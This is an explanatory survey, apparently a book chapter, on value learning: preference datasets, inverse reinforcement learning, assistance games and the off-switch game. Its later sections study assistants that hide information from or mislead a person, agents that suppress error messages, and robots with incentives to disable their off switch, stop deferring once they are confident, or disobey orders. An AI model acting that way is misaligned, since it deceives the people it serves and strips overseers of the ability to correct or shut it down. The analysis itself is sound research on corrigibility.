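A reward model can learn which values people prefer only if the answers they compare express different values. Bhatia and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two popular datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ mostly in style, such as length and tone. If both answers favour immigration, a rater's choice between them doesn't show which side she prefers. UltraFeedback's ratings also come from AI feedback, so they are at best indirect evidence of what people prefer.

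To see how training affects the positions models take, Bhatia and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' positions, often early in training. Fine-tuning on chats between real users and GPT-3.5 made the models more neutral, while fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made them more supportive.

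Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on the standard datasets then changed little, though this fits their results on abortion better than those on climate change. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on abortion, depending on the algorithm, but by as much as 27 points on climate change.

Bhatia and colleagues also created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the data favoured that side. RLHF barely moved it in either direction, which they attribute to the KL penalty. So comparisons can change the values a model expresses, but the effect depends on the algorithm and the model's initial leaning. They cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels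 and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as finding the same pattern for safety.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Supervised fine-tuning imitates demonstrations, so IRL might learn more from the same data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an adversarial method, similar to Ho and Ermon's, that learns a reward and a policy together. The paper argues that this can help the model act sensibly in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

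Wiliński and colleagues use a similar method with a deliberately simple reward. It depends on eight features of an answer, including length, topics and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can inspect what it rewards. They trained a small Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, ignoring ties.

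| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |

The inferred reward worked best as an addition to imitation. It also did better than maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which made the fine-tuned model worse. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment therefore shows that IRL can help one model imitate another, but it provides no direct evidence about learning from people.

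Researchers also use IRL to study what a trained model is pursuing. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the answers of models trained with RLHF as expert demonstrations and recovers rewards that capture the aims of their training, but, as is common with IRL, many rewards fit the same answers. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this with Bayesian IRL, which can also flag prompts where the inferred objective is unreliable. *IR³* (2026) searches the recovered reward for features that encourage reward hacking, where a model scores highly for behaviour the designers didn't want, and tries to repair them.

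When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward they had inferred, its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. They could make this comparison because they had the true reward, but someone auditing a model for unknown aims would not have it.

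## How does an assistance game differ from learning by observation?

IRL assumes that Nora would behave the same way whether or not the robot was there, which is unrealistic if she wants it to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. Nora would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies. The robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself, even if the first few were bad. An assistance game allows for these interactions, which standard IRL leaves out, by modelling Nora and the robot as players who earn the same reward.

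### The parts of the game

The machine player is the assistant, though the early papers call it the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by six elements, which look like this for Nora's drinks machine:

- **States S:** the three states of the mug, which both players can see.
- **Actions:** one set for the person (Aᴴ) and one for the assistant (Aᴿ). Here, both can press either button or wait.
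- **Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ):** these now depend on what both players do.
- **Reward parameters Θ and reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ):** θ is "coffee" or "tea". It stays the same throughout the game, and only the person sees it.
- **Starting distribution P₀(s, θ):** both players know this, so Nora knows that the robot starts at fifty-fifty.
- **Discount factor γ:** the same as before.

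At each step, the players choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)].

Nora's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the assistant's can depend only on what has happened.

In an assistance game, teaching and asking questions earn no reward of their own and are worth doing only because they help the human and robot earn more. According to Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, neural networks that Woodward and colleagues trained to play such a game in 2020 developed their own ways of sharing and seeking information and answering questions.

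The idea of helping someone whose goal is hidden is older than the assistance game. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) built assistants that watched people's actions, inferred their goals and helped. The assistants substantially reduced people's effort in tests with human subjects, which used two game-like environments and the task of finding folders on a desktop computer. But their model, the hidden-goal MDP, treats the person as part of the environment, so she acts on her goal but never acts to reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player in the game, which gives her a reason to teach the assistant her goal.

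### Reducing two players to one

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with a technique from control theory.

Imagine a coordinator who can see the mug and both players' actions but doesn't know Nora's taste. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and Nora a rule, such as "press coffee if you like coffee, and otherwise wait". Nora applies the rule to her taste. The coordinator sees what she does, updates its belief about her taste and gives new instructions.

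The coordinator is a single decision-maker with incomplete information, so its problem is a POMDP. It sees everything except θ, so the problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In Nora's kitchen, the mug has three states and Nora has two possible tastes, so there are six hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. Solving the coordinator's problem therefore gives the best pair of policies.

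It also follows that the assistant's belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for acting well. In the first section, the robot was as sure that Nora was a coffee drinker after one coffee as after two coffees and a tea. An optimal robot can treat these two situations the same way, provided the mug is in the same state.

The coordinator's problem can still be very large, because the coordinator has to choose a whole rule for the person at every step. In the kitchen, it chooses from nine possible rules for Nora and three actions for the robot, which gives 27 options. With ten tastes and ten actions, there would be 10 billion rules for the person alone. Fern and colleagues proved that even the hidden-goal problem, where the person's behaviour is fixed and the environment involves no chance, is PSPACE-complete. No known method solves every such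 problem in a practical amount of time, so larger games need approximate algorithms such as the one by Laidlaw and colleagues.

The best pair of policies describes the most that two players could achieve if they agreed on everything before Nora learned her taste. It doesn't predict what real people will do, since nobody can program Nora to follow her half. There may also be several best pairs, and if Nora picks her half from one and the robot picks its half from another, they can do worse than if neither had tried to play optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work, though they suggest that optimal pairs might help train people to be better teachers.

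### Fixing the person's behaviour

A designer can avoid the coordination problem by choosing a human model, such as the Boltzmann formula, and treating it as part of the environment. The assistant then faces a simpler POMDP. The hidden states are the same, but the assistant chooses only its own action, so Nora's robot has three options at each step instead of 27.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this version in 2020 with learning a reward function first and then acting on it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, say the work showed that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. The assistant has this advantage because it decides what to learn and what to do in the same calculation.

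For example, the assistant asks a question only when the answer could change what it does. The robot in the first section asked Nora which drink she wanted because her answer would decide which button it pressed. If the machine has run out of coffee, the robot is just as uncertain about her taste, but it should press the tea button whatever she says, so asking would only delay her drink. A system designed to reduce its uncertainty about her reward would ask anyway. The assistant can also start with work that is useful whatever θ is, such as rinsing the mug, and wait for Nora to come in and show what she wants.

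A designer who fixes the person's policy can still choose a human model in which she responds to the robot, for example by teaching it. But the robot's plan is only as good as that model, so all the problems with wrong human models apply here too.

The assistant can also influence what it learns. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant decides which doors to unlock in a maze, and the person, who knows where the reward is, then finds the best route. Each choice of doors creates a new maze, so the assistant can collect varied evidence that helps to identify the reward. The paper reports that this gave much better estimates than watching the person in one fixed environment, provided the assistant's choices significantly affected how the environment worked.

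### When an expert gives the wrong lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that demonstrating a task as well as possible can be a bad way to teach it. A person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination, and the assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

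An expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. An assistant that expects this will conclude from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It can't learn more before it acts, so it should plan for the average, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

Now suppose that θ is really 0.49, so she likes staples only slightly more than paperclips.

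| She makes | Worth to her | The assistant makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | **46.92** |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | **51.00** |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | **45.08** |

Giving up 0.02 on her own turn gains her 4.1 on the assistant's. For any θ, choosing two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while choosing one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, one of each is better than two paperclips if θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554.

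If the assistant realises that she is doing this, it will interpret her choices slightly differently. Two staples now mean that θ is below 0.446, and one of each means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. But the assistant's best actions stay the same. Each player's policy is then a best response to the other's, so neither could do better by changing only their own.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27. If the assistant knew θ, the average would be only about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all the value lost to the assistant's ignorance. The example proves that expert demonstrations aren't always optimal, but it doesn't show how much better teaching would be in realistic tasks.

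### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and must collect as much reward as it can by itself. The reward on each square depends on either 3 or 10 features, which measure how close the square is to certain known points.

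The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL. One kind of simulated person demonstrates like an expert, by collecting as much reward as possible. The other chooses a path that maximises

θ · φ(path) − η‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²,

where φ(path) lists the path's feature counts, φ_θ lists the counts that the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to match them. In one example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visits both good areas.

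Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot lost less reward after learning from teachers than after learning from experts. Its estimates were closer to the true reward function and predicted behaviour more accurately. But the simulated teachers knew which algorithm the robot was using and could calculate what it would expect, whereas real people would have to guess.

A follow-up experiment varied β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that sets how reliable the robot assumes the person to be. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate reliability. A robot that assumes people act at random learns nothing from what they do. If it assumes they are perfect, many different rewards predict the same path, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is hers. With an intermediate β, the robot can infer small differences in her preferences from small differences in her path.

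### Teaching and interpretation

A robot that takes a teacher's actions literally wastes part of her effort. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore model both the teacher and the robot. The teacher is pedagogic, meaning she considers how her actions will affect the robot's belief. The robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets her actions on the assumption that she is doing this.

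Write Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for the total reward the pair can expect when the assistant's belief is b. Their method combines three rules:

1. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q).
2. The assistant uses these same probabilities to update its belief with Bayes' rule.
3. The assistant chooses the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.

These rules are circular because the value of an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how valuable the action is to people with different goals. The method works backwards from the end of the task, looking for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

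The test is a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot cook together without talking. In one case, the person wants tomato soup, but the robot expects her to make salad, which needs spinach. She waits for a turn. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to confirm its guess, so she must want soup. A robot using standard IRL sees the same actions but fails to work out what she is making.

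With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| Person's reliability (β) | Standard IRL | Teaching and interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, both methods do little better than picking one of the four recipes at random. The improvement at higher values is impressive, but the person's behavior differs between the two methods as well as the robot's. In the IRL column, she ignores what the robot might infer. The table therefore doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't trying to teach it.

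There can also be more than one consistent way to teach and interpret. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite code works equally well if both players expect it. In the paperclip game, the players could get stuck with a worse code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". By the same calculation as before, they would earn about 68.28 on average instead of 69.27, but neither could do better by changing strategy alone. People often settle on the most obvious code without discussing it, and Fisac and colleagues think that assistants will need to take this into account.

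### The limit of watching

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that if a robot takes a person literally, she may be unable to correct its mistaken guess, however rational she is. In the paper's example, she and the robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. They have stacked two, and each will add one more. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correctly placed block earns 1 and a misplaced one loses 1.

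Someone who ignored the robot would always place her block at the side for the low shape, and would choose between side and top at random for the tall one. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the low shape. If she places her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is only a third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by putting its block at the side. Whenever b is below a third, she can't get the low shape.

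Lazarski and Fisac solve this with a short chain of reasoning:

1. Start with a person who ignores the robot.
2. Work out how a robot would respond if it took her literally and sometimes made mistakes.
3. Work out what a person would do if she anticipated that robot.
4. Have the real robot interpret her actions as coming from the person in step 3.

In step 3, somebody who wants the tall shape now prefers to place her block on top. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, this is worth 1.76 to her, while placing it at the side is worth 1.32 because the robot is then more likely to misunderstand. Somebody who wants the low shape still does best with the side. The robot in step 4 therefore treats "side" as a request for the low shape and "top" as a request for the tall one, whatever its initial belief was.

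One round of this reasoning provably solves the whole game exactly if every goal has its own signal and the person can send any signal without giving anything up. An algorithm can check these conditions quickly. The paperclip game doesn't meet them, because the person has to give up a little of her own production to signal that she likes both items.

The signals also depend on the person being very precise. If the imagined robot's β is 5 instead of 1, the advantage of placing the block on top shrinks from 0.44 to 0.07, and a person with ordinary lapses might not act on it. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about whether pragmatic robots help when people don't behave as the model expects. We can test this in their example by supposing that 20% of people want the low shape and that everybody carries out their strategy perfectly. The average rewards are:

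| | She ignores the robot | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes her literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot expects teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A pragmatic robot does worse with a person who isn't teaching, because she sometimes starts the tall shape at the side, which the robot takes as a request for the low one. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give people more control. That is true here because a person who learns the code can get either shape, but somebody has to tell her the code or give her time to discover it.

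Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how a person and an assistant might discover a code by playing a one-step game many times. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward they earn. The person's algorithm computes a good joint plan from her past preferences and follows her half of it. It changes plans rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

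In the long run, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The block game can still be solved exactly because the 63% limit applies only to methods that must work for every game. But their guarantee holds only if the person follows a demanding algorithm, and it doesn't cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds.

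### What each player has to know

In the original game, both players start with the same prior over θ, and each knows that the other does. Nora needs this to teach well, since she can correct the robot's belief only if she knows what it is. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can calculate the belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour. She needs to know less in the block game, because the right signal is the same for any prior that gives both shapes some probability. But if the robot's prior gives her real preference zero probability, teaching will not help.

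The game also assumes that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops this assumption. Its robot helps a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the rewards which ones she likes. If Nora tries a new tea every day for a week, she may just be curious, and a robot that treats each choice as evidence of a settled taste will stock up even on the teas she disliked.

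Even a person who knows what she wants may have biases that the assistant doesn't know about. De Peuter and Kaski address this in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* by having the assistant advise the person, who continues to make the decisions. The assistant still has to allow for her biases when it interprets her reactions.

### When the person can't see everything

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both players see the whole state, while Emmons and colleagues study games in which each player sees only part of it. The coordinator's problem is then much larger, because each player has a private history of observations and the person alone knows θ. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, a difficulty the original game avoided.

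In an assistance game, the best assistant may reveal its errors even when the person sees only part of what happens. In the previous section, RLHF could train an agent to suppress error messages because raters judged what they saw. Emmons and colleagues describe a similar installation that works half the time, with logging off by default. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't. The best assistant turns logging on so that she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.

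In other cases, an assistant that shares a person's goals does better by limiting what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues use the term "observation interference" for an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward. They identify three reasons an assistant might interfere in this way.

**The assistant can't communicate what it knows.** A person wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which ones will work on her machine but has no way to tell her, so its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If two of the five versions are compatible and she picks at random, this raises her chance of success from 40% to 100%.

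If she knows that the assistant filters the list this way, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal pair never needs interference if we judge the assistant's whole policy, rather than its separate actions, and assume that she knows the policy. The assistant also doesn't need to hide versions if it can send her messages, though in practice messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

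An assistant may have reason to mislead a person in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two ordinary computers on a shared cluster. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. Her choice reveals her preference if she simply picks what looks best, but if she doesn't know about the trick, she also ends up with a false belief about the machine. The assistant wouldn't need the trick if the two could communicate freely, though Emmons and colleagues argue that asking her before every decision would be tiresome.

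**The person makes mistakes.** A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. With a full manual, she knows which is better and by how much. With a short summary, she knows only which is better, so she values it at the average, 4. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary helps because she is much less likely to choose wrongly when the better setting is worth 1.

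This third reason depends on the numbers. If the better setting were worth 1 or 2 instead of 1 or 7, she would earn slightly more with the manual (1.25) than without it (1.23). An assistant would therefore need an accurate model of both the stakes and her mistakes to know that hiding the details would help her.

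## Would an assistant unsure of our preferences let us switch it off?

An assistant that sometimes does better by hiding information from Nora might also do better by disabling its off switch. This worry applies to almost any fixed goal because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the goal can remove the incentive to resist shutdown, and they devised the off-switch game to show how.

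### The game

Suppose Nora's robot finds a box of old letters in the hall and considers shredding them. There is an 80% chance that she would be glad of the space, in which case shredding is worth 10 to her. There is a 20% chance that she treasures the letters, and then it is worth −20. Nora knows which is true. The robot has three options:

- **Act:** shred the letters without giving her a chance to object.
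- **Wait:** tell her the plan, and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.
- **Shut down:** switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If Nora is rational, she allows the shredding when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that Nora allows it, then

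Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

If the person is rational, Δ is never negative. When U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead, which is as good as acting at once. When U is negative, she switches it off, which is as good as shutting down at once. On average, waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because acting at once is worse when U is negative and shutting down at once is worse when U is positive. This is true even if the robot is 99.9% sure that she wants the letters shredded.

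Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot learns from Nora's choice whether U is positive, and Δ is the value of that information. It learns nothing about U from a power cut. If a power cut stopped the robot a quarter of the time, whatever the letters meant to Nora, waiting would be worth only 0.75 × 4 = 3. The robot therefore has a reason to guard against power cuts, but no reason to stop Nora from switching it off.

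### When the person can make mistakes

Now suppose that Nora makes the wrong choice with probability q. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × 20 × q = 8 − 12q,

which is more than 4 only if q is below 1/3.

If the robot were certain that she wanted the letters shredded, acting would be worth 10 and waiting 10 × (1 − q), so any chance of her making a mistake would be a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

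They also work out Δ for a person who follows the Boltzmann formula and so rarely makes costly mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections happened at random, like power cuts. The first term offsets this loss, but it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

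Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but achieved less for the person. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and the Boltzmann formula. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, five numbers determine the robot's best choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case.

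The result can change when Nora's two kinds of mistake have different rates. Suppose she stops a useful shredding with probability q₁ and allows a harmful one with probability q₂. Waiting is then worth 8 − 8q₁ − 4q₂, which is better than acting if 2q₁ + q₂ is below 1. If she never stops a useful shredding, the robot should wait even if she allows nine in ten harmful ones. It should act if she stops more than half of the useful ones, even if she catches every harmful one.

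### Fully updated deference

Suppose Nora makes mistakes 10% of the time, and let p be the robot's probability that shredding would be harmful. Waiting prevents a loss of 20 with probability 0.9p, an expected benefit of 18p. It also forgoes a gain of 10 with probability 0.1 × (1 − p), an expected loss of 1 − p. The robot should therefore wait only if 18p is more than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/19, or about 5%.

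At a 20% probability that Nora cares about old letters, the robot waits, and she lets it shred them. Her approval is nine times as likely if she doesn't care about old letters, so the probability that she cares falls to 1/37, or 2.7%. After this one approval, the robot shreds the contents of a second box of the same kind without asking.

Below the threshold, a veto wouldn't change the robot's conclusion. If the robot asked about the second box anyway and Nora switched it off, the probability of harm would rise back to 20%, where shredding is still worth 4 on average.

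The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because Nora knows something that it doesn't, but this also gives it a reason to learn what she knows. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain. If nothing she does could reduce its uncertainty, it should act on its best estimate.

The robot might not need Nora's decisions to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information about the person's preferences in their game, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. If Nora's diary would settle whether she treasures the letters, disabling the switch and reading the diary would be worth 8, compared with 6.8 for waiting for Nora, with her 10% error rate.

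People who worry about this usually want a more durable kind of cooperation. Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", in the words that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible system should:

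- have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent anybody from pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it itself;
- create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

Nora's robot violates the second requirement as soon as p falls below 1/19.

Russell replies that a robot that knows more about Nora's preferences needs less correction. When p is 1/37, acting is worth about 9.2 and waiting about 8.7, so if the robot's numbers are right, she is better off if it acts without asking. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* adds the qualification that people may know facts the robot doesn't. The robot could be right that Nora wants the letters gone and still not know that her passport is in the box. If it allows for that possibility, it stays uncertain about the value of shredding even when it is sure of her preferences.

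### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The reply depends on the robot's numbers being right. Suppose the chance of harm is 20%, but a programmer has entered 4% as the robot's prior. The robot shreds the first box at once, which yields 4 on average, when waiting would have yielded 6.8. An off switch is most useful when somebody has made a mistake like this, but the mistake also removes the robot's reason to let itself be switched off.

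Carey built a series of small games to demonstrate the problem. In the simplest, a system chooses between a plan worth 2 − 52θ to the person and an alternative worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. With that error, the system calculates that the plan is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses the plan whatever the person tells it about θ. In 5% of cases, the system has the error and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she would be better off without the system.

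Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey considers three repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Force the system to obey the command | Works, unless the system can avoid situations in which she can give the command |
| Also reward it heavily for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing |
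| Instead, make shutting down worth as much to it as carrying on | Works if avoiding the command costs it a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small gain |

The small gain in the last row could come from taking the off switch apart and using the components for something else.

The earlier theorems assume that the robot has a correct prior and a reward function that is correct apart from the unknown θ, so they don't cover these games. Carey argues that uncertainty could guarantee deference only if the robot were uncertain about everything that might matter, which is computationally intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with a value-learning system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this may be possible within assistance games, but he doesn't construct such a system. He chose the sizes and probabilities of error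 in his games to make his point, so they don't indicate how often real systems would fail.

### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders in general. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that with a correct model, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she sometimes gives the wrong order. In simulations, the robot that inferred her preferences obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

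The less rational a person is, the more she eventually gains from a disobedient robot. But the gains take longer to appear, because the robot learns less from each of her orders.

These benefits depend on the robot's list of features Nora might care about. Suppose the robot assumes that she only wants deliveries to be fast and quiet, and she orders it to take a slower, noisier route because a neighbour's dog bites people on the other one. No weighting of speed and quiet makes her order the best choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters should therefore include too many features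 rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to notice that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it finds the reward function that makes the order most probable and checks whether that function would have recommended it. This check should nearly always succeed if the list is complete, so if it often fails, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial period of ten orders, this method improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen those of the others.

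Carey describes a fault that the test would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person always orders the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. It then takes the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey her orders to shut down.

### When each player knows something the other doesn't

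In the original game, Nora knows her own preferences and everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player have private information. They find that the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even if the person never makes a mistake.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

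| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she doesn't know which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair earn (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

They do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the old code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is useful. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

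An assistant that could describe its code to her would not need to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting is among the best policies. But they also construct games with limited communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three operating systems, she at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the best assistant always waits. When she can see the full version number, the best assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other immediately. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she benefits even though she loses some control.

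Whether this is a worry depends on what the payoffs include. If they capture everything Nora cares about, the assistant that acts alone serves her best by definition. But Garber and colleagues point out that such payoffs may omit some of what people want, and Nora might well care about having the final say. Their examples also assume a single round, a shared reward and free feedback. They credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result needs free feedback too. If the time and annoyance of answering the robot's question about the letters lowered Nora's payoff by 5, waiting would be worth only 3 even if she never made mistakes, and the robot should act.

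### Does the robot want to learn, and can it?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI unsure of our preferences might still not defer to us. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The proof that waiting is never worse compares averages, but a robot could instead plan for the worst case, as Rob did to avoid lava in the section on corrections and instructions. Suppose a robot using this rule finds Nora's letters, and she makes mistakes 10% of the time. In the worst case, the letters are precious and waiting is worth 0.1 × −20 = −2, while shutting down is always worth 0. The robot would switch itself off instead of asking her. This is safer than shredding the letters, but it makes the robot useless.

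The second reason applies even when the person behaves perfectly. In the block game from the previous section, a robot that took the person literally could build the wrong shape whatever she did. Lazarski and Fisac treat this limit on what the robot can learn as a source of incorrigibility.

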